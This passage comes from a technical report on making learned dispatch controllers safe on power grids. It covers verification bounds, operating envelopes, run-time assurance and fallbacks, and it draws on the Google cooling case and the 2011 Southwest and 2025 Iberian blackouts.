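The penalty did not change the power networks' optimality score, which measures how close their costs came to the solver's. The voltage network's score fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid but rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus grid. Accuracy fell more clearly at individual buses. On the 793-bus grid, the average match between predicted and actual load at each bus fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for real power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training took 28 hours instead of 20.

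Giraud and colleagues claim to have verified all operating limits, meaning that they calculated a ceiling on how far the models could exceed each kind of limit. This does not guarantee that the models always stay within the limits. For the voltage network, only the line limits on the 57-bus grid had a ceiling of zero. The penalty also averages over components, so one generator can keep a high ceiling while most have low ones. The researchers point out that an operator can hold generator outputs within their limits directly, but voltages and line flows depend on the whole grid.

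### Larger networks and one-sided bounds

Researchers have also applied verification to much larger neural networks, though with a weaker kind of result. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied models that decide which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. Their program searches for the loads and settings under which a model's decisions would cut off the most customer demand, even if operators then redispatched the generators optimally. The largest model had almost 10 million parameters, and the search took about 30 seconds on a grid of 118 buses.

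For every model, the program found 1.1 to 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst of 100 random samples. This is a lower bound on the worst case, because the search can stop at a local maximum and its simplified AC equations underestimate shedding. The result can therefore give engineers a reason to reject a model but cannot prove that a model is safe. Chevalier and colleagues leave calculating an upper bound to future work.

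Memory also limits the size of the neural networks that engineers can verify. Standard bound-propagation programs keep all of a network's weights and bounding coefficients on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods used to train large models so that this data can be divided among several processors. The paper is about neural networks in general. More memory does not by itself make the bounds tighter.

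### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one set of trained weights, one range of inputs and one description of the grid. For the one-neuron model, the proof guarantees an overload of at most 2 MW. The table shows how far the overload can rise if one of the assumptions changes:

| Change | Highest flow on line 1–3 | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 182 MW | 2 MW |
| Demand reaches 330 MW | 184 MW | 4 MW |
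| Retraining changes the weight from 1.8 to 1.5 | 185 MW | 5 MW |
| Demand is 300 MW but the model receives 270 MW | 190 MW | 10 MW |
| Hot weather lowers the line's limit to 170 MW | 182 MW | 12 MW |
| Line 1–2 opens | 270 MW | 90 MW |

The proof remains mathematically correct in every row, but it no longer applies to the grid the model is operating. Engineers can allow for some of these changes in advance, for example by widening the input range to include meter error or by verifying the model for several topologies. At five minutes each, checking all 411 single outages of the 300-bus test network would take about 34 hours on one laptop, and checking every pair of outages would take more than nine months. Engineers also need a new proof each time they retrain the model.

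These proofs examine one dispatch at a time, so they do not cover how the grid behaves over time. A model could stay within every limit and still help cause growing swings when measurements are delayed or when it interacts with other controllers. Giraud and colleagues also leave for future work the limits on how fast generators can change their output. A proof about the neural network does not cover the software that prepares its inputs, so an indexing bug like the one in GridSFM-Open could invalidate the guarantee.

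### Proof in advance or a test of each output

Klamkin and colleagues argue against using verification to decide whether to adopt a model. They say it takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic" conclusions, because a model with a very bad worst case may still predict well almost all the time, and a run-time test can catch the exceptions. The 118-bus models of Venzke and colleagues are an example. Their worst-case line overload was 511 MW, but the largest in 100,000 samples was under 16 MW.

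The argument for testing each output instead of proving limits in advance is strong for five-minute dispatch, where there is usually time for a power flow and contingency analysis. If the operator also has a reliable fallback, testing is enough to catch violations of the limits the test includes, and the model needs no proof. The test also remains useful after retraining or a known change in topology. A proof still helps engineers find the conditions under which the model might fail many tests in a row, so they can retrain it or prepare the fallback.

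A proof can replace the power flow test when a controller has to act before a power flow could finish. This is safe only if the ceiling is zero or small enough to cover with a margin, and if a quick comparison confirms that the present inputs and topology are among those verified. In the one-neuron example, subtracting 6 MW from generator 1's predicted output lowers the flow by 2 MW at every demand, so the flow never exceeds 180 MW in the verified range. At demands up to 270 MW, where the original prediction was already optimal, this margin costs $120 an hour. No such margin is practical for the 793-bus grid's voltage ceiling of 0.35 per unit, which is more than three times the width of the whole permitted voltage range in Jiangsu (0.10 per unit).

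An undetected error in the network record can make both the proof and the power-flow check unreliable, because the comparison used to determine whether the proof applies may rely on the same record as the power flow.

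## Hard operating envelopes and fallback control

An operating envelope is the set of limits that a controller may not cross, whatever it computes. Some of these limits work without any record of the network. If software never lets generator 1 in the three-bus network exceed 180 MW, losing line 1–2 cannot overload line 1–3. This holds even if the record still shows line 1–2 as closed and the learned model, the power flow and the proof all rely on that record. But the limit also applies in the many hours when line 1–2 is in service and generator 1 could safely produce more.

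### Who sets the limits

An equipment rating is the most that a line, transformer or generator can carry or produce without damage. System operating limits protect the grid as a whole, for example by capping the flow over a corridor so that losing one line does not make voltages collapse. Ramp limits restrict how quickly a generator can change its output. Australian distribution companies, which run the local networks, send export and import limits to homes with solar panels or batteries.

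| Limit | Who sets it | When it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment rating | The equipment's owner | With the season or the weather | Line 1–3 carries at most 180 MW |
| System operating limit | The grid's operators | With new studies or a new topology | Generator 1 produces at most 180 MW, to survive the loss of line 1–2 |
| Ramp limit | The generator's owner | With the condition of the plant | Generator 2 rises by at most 6 MW a minute |
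| Flexible export limit | The distribution company | Every 5 or 15 minutes | A home exports at most 10 kW per phase |

Different organisations can set different limits for the same line, as FirstEnergy and its neighbours did for the Sammis–Star line in 2003. Software that enforced FirstEnergy's higher rating would have accepted flows that the neighbours considered an overload.

### Clipping and projection

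The simplest way to enforce a limit is clipping, which replaces any value outside its range with the nearest permitted one. It fails for dispatch because the outputs have to add up to demand. Suppose demand is 300 MW and a model proposes 260 MW from generator 1 and 40 MW from a second generator. Line 1–3 would carry about 187 MW, 7 MW over its limit, so the software clips generator 1 to its cap of 240 MW. The generators now produce only 280 MW, 20 MW less than demand.

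Frequency then falls, and automatic controls raise output to close the gap. If generator 1 supplies the missing 20 MW, the grid returns to 260/40 and the overload recurs. If the two generators share the increase equally, line 1–3 carries about 183 MW. The line stays within its limit only if generator 2 supplies all 20 MW, which clipping does not ensure.

Projection, the repair method used for DC-OPF, enforces the balance and the limits together. It turns the 260/40 proposal into 240/60 MW.

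Ramp limits cause the same problem in the other direction. If the generators are now at 180/120 MW and can move by 50 MW and 30 MW respectively within five minutes, clipping turns the 260/40 MW proposal into 230/90 MW. Both outputs are within their ranges, but the total is 20 MW too high. Projection gives 210/90 MW. Generator 1 can use only 30 MW of its 50 MW range because generator 2 cannot reduce its output any faster.

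Sometimes no dispatch satisfies every limit. These two generators can add at most 80 MW in five minutes, so they cannot follow a 100 MW jump in demand. The software then has to report the failure, and the operator has to use reserves or disconnect customers.

### A cap that moves with the network

The 240 MW cap on generator 1 applies only when all lines are in service and demand is 300 MW. With all lines in service, the cap is 540 MW minus demand, so it falls to 210 MW when demand rises to 330 MW. When line 1–2 opens, the cap is 180 MW at any demand. An envelope that follows these changes allows the cheapest dispatch, but it needs the correct topology. If the record still showed line 1–2 as closed after it had opened, the envelope would still permit 240 MW at a demand of 300 MW.

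Always using the lower cap removes this dependence. At a constant demand of 300 MW, it raises the cost from $7,200 to $8,400 an hour, or by about $10.5 million a year. An operator who already keeps the grid secure against the loss of line 1–2 (N-1 security) has to use the same 180 MW cap anyway, so protecting against an outdated record adds no cost.

The method does not extend to every combination of outages. If lines 1–2 and 1–3 were both open, generator 1 would have no path to the load, so the only safe cap would be zero. With that cap in place, generator 2 would supply all 300 MW for $12,000 an hour, even when every line was working.

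### Flexible export limits in Australia

Australia has compared fixed and moving limits on thousands of homes. Rooftop solar panels in a neighbourhood reach peak output at about the same time, which can raise local voltages too far or overload a transformer. Distribution companies first gave each home a fixed export limit, such as 5 kW per phase (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026, *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes*). A fixed limit has to be safe in the worst conditions, so it also restricts exports when the network has room for more.

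With a flexible limit, the company estimates how much solar power each transformer can take, divides the spare capacity among the homes and sends each home a new limit over the internet. Energex, in Queensland, does this every five minutes, and SA Power Networks, in South Australia, every 15. If a home's inverter, which connects the panels to the grid, does not receive a new limit in time, it has to fall back to a low fixed limit, such as 1.5 kW per phase.

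In the trial described in SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), flexible limits on solar exports ranged from 1.5 to 10 kW per phase in congested parts of the network. On average, homes were allowed to export 10 kW or the full capacity of their system 99.4% of the time. A permanent limit of 1.5 kW would have restricted exports all year to prevent problems that arose less than 1% of the time. Lower limits may be needed more often as more homes join and share the same capacity. By 2025, more than 88% of eligible customers chose the flexible option, according to SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* (2025).

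Flexible limits can also be wrong. *Determining the impact of update frequency on operating envelope efficacy*, a study for Australia's market operator, AEMO, notes that a forecast error can restrict customers needlessly or let them push the network past its limits. Updating more often makes the forecasts more accurate but costs more. In *Dynamic operating envelopes*, Geth warns that poor network data can bias the limits and that very few schemes model the low-voltage lines explicitly.

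An envelope also gives no protection if the equipment does not follow it. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) reports a test that Energy Queensland, which owns Energex, ran on the afternoon of 21 August 2024. In three five-minute steps, the company lowered homes' flexible limits, sent a limit of 1.5 kW to everyone, and then cancelled the programme so that homes would have to revert to their fixed limits. Of the sampled homes with flexible limits and a working connection, 43% exported more than they should have, compared with 76% of homes that had registered no connection.

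The company's laboratory tests also found faults in the fallback. When the internet connection failed, the tested system dropped immediately to its minimum export instead of ramping down. When the local gateway was unreachable, the inverter went to zero instead of the 1.5 kW in the customer's agreement. A sudden drop at one home is harmless, but if an internet outage made 10,000 homes drop from 5 kW to 1.5 kW at once, the grid would lose 35 MW. Australia's newer test procedures cover both lost communications and ramp rates.

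### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can prove safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its use in aircraft, cars and spacecraft. Its best-known form, called the Simplex architecture, works in four steps:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
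2. A monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. A simpler, trusted controller supplies an alternative.
4. A switching rule lets the proposal through if the predicted state is safe and otherwise uses the alternative.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. If u is the proposed action, u_b the trusted one and S the set of safe states, the system applies

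u, if the predicted next state is in S; u_b, otherwise.

The US Air Force uses a run-time assurance system on its F-16 fighters. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and his aircraft went into a dive. The system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

In dispatch, the untrusted controller would be the learned model, the monitor could be a conventional solver running contingency analysis, and the trusted alternative could be a costlier dispatch with wide margins. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the alternative only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It can perform worse than the learned model. Because the monitor treats the learned model as a black box, engineers can retrain the model without repeating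 the safety analysis. A proof about the model's weights would have to be redone.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The safe set S has to be smaller than the set of states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If the brakes can slow the car by a and the wall is at a distance d, the car is safe only while its speed v satisfies

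v² ≤ 2ad.

A generator's ramp limit determines how quickly the fallback can reduce the flow on an overloaded line. Suppose that line 1–3 can carry up to 210 MW for five minutes after a failure and must then be back at 180 MW. When line 1–2 opens, the fallback has to move output from generator 1 to generator 2. Generator 2 can increase its output by 6 MW a minute, or 30 MW in the five minutes.

| Generator 1 before the failure | Flow on line 1–3 before | Flow just after | Can the fallback recover? |
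|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 160 MW | 180 MW | No action needed |
| 210 MW | 170 MW | 210 MW | Yes, in exactly five minutes |
| 240 MW | 180 MW | 240 MW | No |

All three dispatches are within the limits before the failure. A monitor that checked only present flows would accept 240 MW, even though the fallback could not restore the grid to its limits after a failure at that output. If generator 2 could ramp up by only 4 MW a minute, the highest recoverable output would be 200 MW instead of 210 MW. The monitor therefore has to account for how fast the fallback can act as well as how much power the grid can carry.

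### A test on a simulated microgrid

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this method to a microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage of a solar installation and had to keep it within 3% of 480 volts. The trusted alternative was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power. The team identified a set of states from which they proved the droop controller would always keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor estimated whether the neural network's next action would take the microgrid outside that set, allowing for the largest possible error in the estimate.

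To find out whether the monitor switched too early, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched when the voltage was still 0.46% below its limit, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before it would have crossed. The researchers derived the switching rule from a simplified model of the microgrid. In that configuration, the model differed from the detailed simulator by at most 0.08%, so the margin was larger than the known modelling error.

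The neural network brought the voltage to its target in 29% to 34% less time than the droop controller. The monitor never had to intervene in those runs, so the system kept this speed advantage. However, each run lasted only ten seconds, and the largest configuration had three power sources. A transmission grid has far more variables, which makes it much harder to find a set of states that is provably safe.

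### Handing control back

After the trusted controller takes over, the system needs a rule for when the learned controller may resume. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the trusted controller stays in charge permanently. The system then loses the benefits of the learned controller after a single error. Returning control at once can be worse, because the learned controller may repeat its proposal and trigger another switch. A dispatch program that alternated between 240/60 and 180/120 MW would move 60 MW back and forth every few minutes.

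Damare and colleagues return control to the neural network only when the state is far enough from danger to stay safe for several steps at its present rate of change. Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the trusted controller is active, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. On a grid, retraining could change how strongly the model responds to errors, so engineers should test it for swings before it resumes control.

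The trusted fallback controller can be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a proof that the fallback is safe. This approach could suit AC dispatch, where nobody can guarantee in advance that a conventional solver will converge.

### Safety filters

A safety filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible instead of replacing it. It often relies on a barrier function h, which is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

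dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the recoverable limit of 210 MW, the barrier function can be h = 210 − P₁. The condition then becomes

dP₁/dt ≤ α (210 − P₁).

With α = 0.2 per minute, generator 1 may increase its output by 6 MW a minute at 180 MW, by 2 MW a minute at 200 MW, and not at all at 210 MW. If the learned model outputs an increase of 10 MW a minute at 180 MW, the filter reduces it to 6 MW a minute. When demand is constant, a complete filter would also require generator 2 to reduce its output at the same rate, since changing generator 1 alone would unbalance supply and demand, as clipping does.

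The formula assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it runs only every five minutes, generator 1's output can rise at 6 MW a minute for the whole interval and end at exactly 210 MW. With α = 0.3, it could rise at 9 MW a minute and reach 225 MW before the next check. The product of α and the interval must therefore not exceed 1. A smaller α is safer but slows generator 1 even when it is far from the limit.

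*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists two weaknesses of barrier filters. They can chatter, meaning their output flips rapidly between values, and they must solve an optimisation problem during operation. The computing time matters for a controller that acts every few milliseconds, but much less for five-minute dispatch.

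### Fallbacks for dispatch

Customers still need power after the software rejects a dispatch, so a grid cannot stop safely the way a car can. The simplest fallback is to hold the last accepted dispatch while automatic controls follow changes in demand, but the held dispatch gradually loses its margin.

Suppose the last accepted dispatch is 170/130 MW and demand is rising by 2 MW a minute. If generator 1 covers the whole increase, its margin of 10 MW below the secure cap lasts five minutes. If the generators share the increase equally, it lasts ten. In general, the margin lasts for

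margin ÷ (generator 1's share × growth in demand per minute).

An operator can extend this time by assigning the increase to generator 2 in advance. However, a change in topology immediately invalidates the dispatch's N-1 check, because nobody has tested the dispatch on the new network.

| Fallback | What it needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Last accepted dispatch | Automatic controls that follow demand | Until the margin is used up or the topology changes |
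| New dispatch from a conventional solver | Correct data and time to converge | About one dispatch interval |
| Dispatch prepared for a particular outage | Correct identification of the outage | While demand stays in the range it was prepared for |
| Generators' local response to frequency | No signal from the control room | A few minutes, since it ignores line limits |

When a dispatch is rejected, it is sensible to hold the last one for one interval while a conventional solver computes a replacement. This fails if the reason for the rejection also disables the solver, for example when the control room has lost its measurements. At least one fallback should therefore work from information stored at the power station, as Australian inverters store a fixed export limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a check that can run before the emergency. It simulates the fallback over a fixed period and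 accepts a new action only if the fallback would stay within limits throughout and end in a state known to be safe.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, recommends an off-switch and rule-based backups for every AI system on the grid. Control should pass to operators or to these rules when an output is outside its expected bounds or the model reports low confidence. Some utilities also use a watchdog, a separate program that monitors the AI's input data and computing time. Low confidence is the weakest of these triggers, because a model can be confident and wrong about conditions that were absent from its training data.

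Stewart and colleagues suggest running a new model alongside human operators first, then letting it act with their approval, and automating it only after it has met clear criteria, such as being correct 99% of the time. In five-minute dispatch, that threshold would still allow about 1,050 wrong answers a year, so the model would need the envelope and the fallback even after meeting it.

### Google's data-centre cooling

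Google has used a learned controller on industrial equipment within limits set by operators. From 2016, its AI recommended settings for cooling its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. Staff found this too much work. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

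Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect temperature and energy use. The software discards actions it is too uncertain about and chooses the one it expects to save the most energy within its safety limits. It then checks that action against a list of limits written by the data centre's operators. The action is sent from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

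If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Staff can also switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules then take over. The changeover is gradual to avoid the kind of sudden jump that Energy Queensland found in its laboratory. The second check matters because it still works if the cloud connection delivers a corrupted or outdated instruction.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30% better nine months later. They say they kept the AI to a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. The earlier advisory system had saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The 30% and 40% figures may refer to different sites and baselines, so the difference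 between them does not measure the savings lost to the narrower limits.

The case shows that a company can run a learned controller in closed loop for months and still save energy. It is weaker evidence about safety, since Google published no count of rejected actions or failovers. Control errors are also easier to contain in cooling than on a power grid. A building warms up over minutes and a bad setting affects one site, while an overloaded line can trip in seconds and shift its power onto other lines.

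### The price of protection

Limits on a single machine, such as a generator's maximum output, cost nothing when the model is right, so there is little reason to leave them out. Limits that guard against an unnoticed change in the network are harder to justify. In the three-bus example, dispatch costs $7,800 an hour with the recoverable cap of 210 MW. Always using a cap of 180 MW costs $600 an hour more, or about $5.3 million a year. If an unnoticed outage of line 1–2 caused $100 million of damage, the lower cap would pay for itself only if such damage would otherwise occur more often than about once every 19 years.

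An envelope that tightens when its data becomes unreliable can avoid most of this cost. In the Australian scheme, for example, homes that lose contact also lose their flexible limit. A dispatch program could allow generator 1 up to 210 MW while the status signal for line 1–2 is recent and matches the meter readings, and 180 MW otherwise. If the data were unreliable 1% of the time, the average extra cost would be $6 an hour instead of $600. Generator 2 could make the change within five minutes, so line 1–3 would survive even if line 1–2 had opened at the moment the signal was lost.

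The meter comparison is essential to this design. In 2003 the Midwest ISO's program had the wrong status for the Stuart–Atlanta line, so an envelope that tightened only when a signal was missing would not have tightened.

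## Earlier automatic controls on the grid and their failures

For decades, grid operators have relied on automatic controls that act without human approval. Between dispatches, some adjust generators, others disconnect faulty equipment, and a few cut off customers or split the grid to keep the rest running. These controls are the nearest precedent for closed-loop use of a learned dispatch model. The table gives typical arrangements, though settings vary between regions and power stations.

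| Control | Trigger | Action | Speed | Limit of its authority | When it is out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Frequency leaves a narrow band | Changes one generator's output | Seconds | That generator's spare capacity | The generator is at full output, or another plant controller overrides it |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) | The area control error is not zero | Sends new outputs to selected generators | A signal every few seconds, full effect in minutes | The range each generator has made available | Measurements are unreliable, or operators take over during a large disturbance |
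| Protection relay | Current, voltage or their ratio crosses a setting | Opens the breakers around one element | Under 0.1 seconds for most short circuits on large lines, longer for overloads | The element or zone it protects | Maintenance, usually with a second relay in service |
| Underfrequency load shedding | Frequency falls below a threshold | Disconnects a block of customers | A fraction of a second | The blocks chosen in advance | Maintenance, or voltage too low for a reliable measurement |
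| Remedial action scheme | A particular outage or overload | Trips chosen generators, lines or customers | A fraction of a second to several seconds | A fixed list of actions | Operators or software disarm it when flows are too low for the outage to matter |

### Governors and automatic generation control

A governor measures the speed of its own generator, which follows the grid's frequency, and adjusts the flow of steam, gas or water to the turbine. The change in output is

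ΔP = −P_max × Δf / (R f₀),

where P_max is the generator's capacity, Δf the deviation in frequency, f₀ the nominal frequency and R a setting called the droop, commonly 5%. On a 60 Hz grid, a 300 MW generator with 5% droop adds 6 MW when frequency falls by 0.06 Hz. Governors all over the grid respond to nearly the same frequency, so hundreds of generators share a shortage without exchanging messages.

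Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to nominal, because the extra output lasts only while frequency stays low. AGC then brings frequency and exchanges with neighbours back to schedule. It works from the area control error (ACE), which in simplified form is

ACE = (Nₐ − Nₛ) − 10B (Fₐ − Fₛ).

Nₐ and Nₛ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that reflects how strongly the area responds to frequency. The full North American formula also corrects for known metering errors.

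Suppose an area should export 200 MW but exports only 150 MW, frequency is 59.98 Hz and B is −50. Then

ACE = (150 − 200) − 10 (−50)(59.98 − 60) = −50 − 10 = −60 MW,

and AGC raises generation by 60 MW. Now suppose a generator fails in a neighbouring area instead. Frequency again falls to 59.98 Hz, this area's governors add 10 MW, and its exports rise to 210 MW. The two terms cancel and the ACE is zero. AGC therefore leaves the governors' help in place, and only the area with the shortage has to make a lasting correction.

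AGC has only a few inputs, and one bad reading can make it adjust generation wrongly. If exports are 200 MW but a faulty meter is stuck at 150 MW, the ACE is −50 MW and AGC raises generation. Because the reading stays the same, AGC keeps raising generation until the generators reach the end of their range or the rise in frequency offsets the false shortage. Operators commonly install duplicate meters on the lines to neighbouring areas for this reason, and they suspend AGC when the readings disagree.

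### Relays and emergency schemes

Distance relays, a common type of relay on long lines, divide voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops. If the ratio is normally 1 and the relay trips below 0.55, a short circuit that lowers the ratio to 0.1 clearly trips it. But a heavily loaded line with 90% of its normal voltage and 1.8 times its normal current has a ratio of 0.5, so the relay trips even though nothing is broken. A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line for this reason in 2003.

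Underfrequency load shedding disconnects customers in blocks as frequency falls. In continental Europe, where the grid runs at 50 Hz, the first mandatory step comes at 49.0 Hz. Planners choose the steps with simulations that often use a single frequency for the whole grid, though frequency varies by location in the first seconds of a disturbance. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, an independent review of Britain's plans, warns that such a simplified model may miss local problems that affect protection schemes.

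Remedial action schemes let a grid carry more power than N-1 security would otherwise allow. In the three-bus network, the 240/60 MW dispatch costs $1,200 an hour less than the secure 180/120 MW dispatch. But if line 1–2 failed, line 1–3 would have to carry 240 MW, and its limit is 180 MW. A scheme could respond within a second by cutting 60 MW from generator 1 and disconnecting 60 MW of customer demand, which would reduce the flow on line 1–3 to 180 MW. Operators would need to arm the scheme only when generator 1 produced more than 180 MW.

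If each use of the scheme interrupts 60 MW for an hour and customers value the lost energy at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, each interruption costs $600,000, the same as 500 hours of secure dispatch. The scheme therefore saves money if line 1–2 fails less often than about once every three weeks. But the grid now depends on the scheme working correctly. Line 1–3 is overloaded by a third if the signal that line 1–2 has opened does not arrive, and customers lose power unnecessarily if a false signal arrives.

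### How often protection misoperates

A misoperation occurs when a protection system fails to trip, trips too late or trips without need. Utilities in North America report misoperations to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. According to NERC's annual reliability reports from around 2020, roughly 7% of protection system operations were misoperations, and wrong settings were among the most common causes. Remedial action schemes operate much less often, so a percentage for them would be based on few events.

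The 7% figure is based only on trips and failures to trip, and excludes all the times when a relay correctly did nothing. A digital relay that compares its measurements with its settings 60 times a second makes about 1.9 billion comparisons a year and may trip twice. A 7% error rate would be too high for dispatch, because every run of a dispatch program takes effect and more than 7,000 dispatches a year would be bad.

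The figure also leaves out many bad outcomes, because a relay that trips where its engineers intended counts as having operated correctly, even if the setting was a poor choice for the grid as a whole.

### Arizona and Southern California, 8 September 2011

During the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, protection systems worked as intended and still spread the failure. According to the inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012), the blackout unfolded in 11 minutes and cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico.

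The 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout began when a 500 kV line in Arizona, Hassayampa–North Gila, tripped during maintenance work (Mirheydar, 2012, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout*). The line was part of a major corridor that carries power from Arizona to San Diego. It had tripped before, as recently as July, without causing a cascade. This time, San Diego's demand was high on a hot afternoon, and its own generators were producing well below their summer peak. The line's power shifted at once to smaller lines further north, owned by a utility called the Imperial Irrigation District.

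Two of that utility's transformers, at Coachella Valley, were soon overloaded. Their emergency rating was 110% of the normal rating, and their relays tripped at 127%. Both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds after the first line did, before operators could respond. A guideline cited in the inquiry calls for a trip setting of at least 150% of the nameplate rating or 115% of the emergency rating, whichever is greater. If the nameplate and normal ratings were the same, the guideline required a setting of at least 150%, and the utility's setting just met the lower threshold of 126.5%.

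More transformers, lines and generators tripped in the following minutes, until the only route left into San Diego was Path 44, a group of five 230 kV lines from the Los Angeles area. The overload on Path 44 triggered an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station that separated San Diego from Los Angeles. Both nuclear units shut down, and San Diego and Baja California lost power.

The separated area could not survive partly because it generated much less power than it used. San Diego and Baja California had been generating 4,168 MW, and their utilities lost a total of 6,443 MW of demand. Even with every local generator running, the area would have been about a third short of demand, whereas planners in North America usually size underfrequency load shedding for a shortage of about a quarter.

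Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, classed it as a "Safety Net", a last defence against rare events outside normal planning. Neither Edison nor any other affected organisation had studied how it would affect the grid's reliability. The inquiry's criticism is that nobody had checked how the scheme and the other protection would work together during plausible failures. The scheme itself was not necessarily a bad idea, because leaving an overloaded Path 44 in service would also have been risky.

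FERC and NERC also found that the operating limits for Hassayampa–North Gila and Path 44 were wrong that day because the engineers who calculated them had not accounted for protection systems. A learned dispatch model held to those limits, or an independent solver checking against them, would have accepted an insecure dispatch.

The inquiry put most of the blame on poor planning and on operators' limited view of their neighbours' networks. The grid was not N-1 secure before the first line failed. The joint report made 27 recommendations, according to *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* by WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid. One was to study all protection and separation schemes periodically, including what happens if they operate by mistake.

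Operators were supposed to restore N-1 security within 30 minutes, but the cascade took only 11 minutes. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a European case with a similar timing problem. A broken wire tripped a 400 kV line, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected drop in generation caused growing overloads.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Rising voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and the emergency controls could not stop the rise. More than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind.

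Keeping voltage down requires equipment that absorbs reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants did so at a fixed power factor, in constant proportion to the real power they produced. A plant that absorbs 20 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar if its output fell to 50 MW, and the voltage around it would rise. A plant in voltage-control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose. EPRI (2025), a US research organisation for the power industry, notes that Spain had required plants to have this capability for many years but had not used it. The system operator was due to start using it in late 2025.

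In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations by reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines. That worked, but it left the Spanish lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
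|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
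| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others and tripped more of them. The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the transformer trip. The feedback amplified the disturbance, as in an unstable controller, but the voltage did not swing back because tripped plants could not reconnect in time to lower it.

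Several automatic and manual controls could have slowed the voltage rise. Conventional generators adjust their reactive power automatically, but some large ones reached the required value less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no standard for how quickly they had to respond. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and had no time to reconnect them.

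Protection settings sped up the cascade. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some tripped below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have kept them connected through a brief peak. Rooftop solar systems, which the grid operators could neither monitor nor control, also disconnected.

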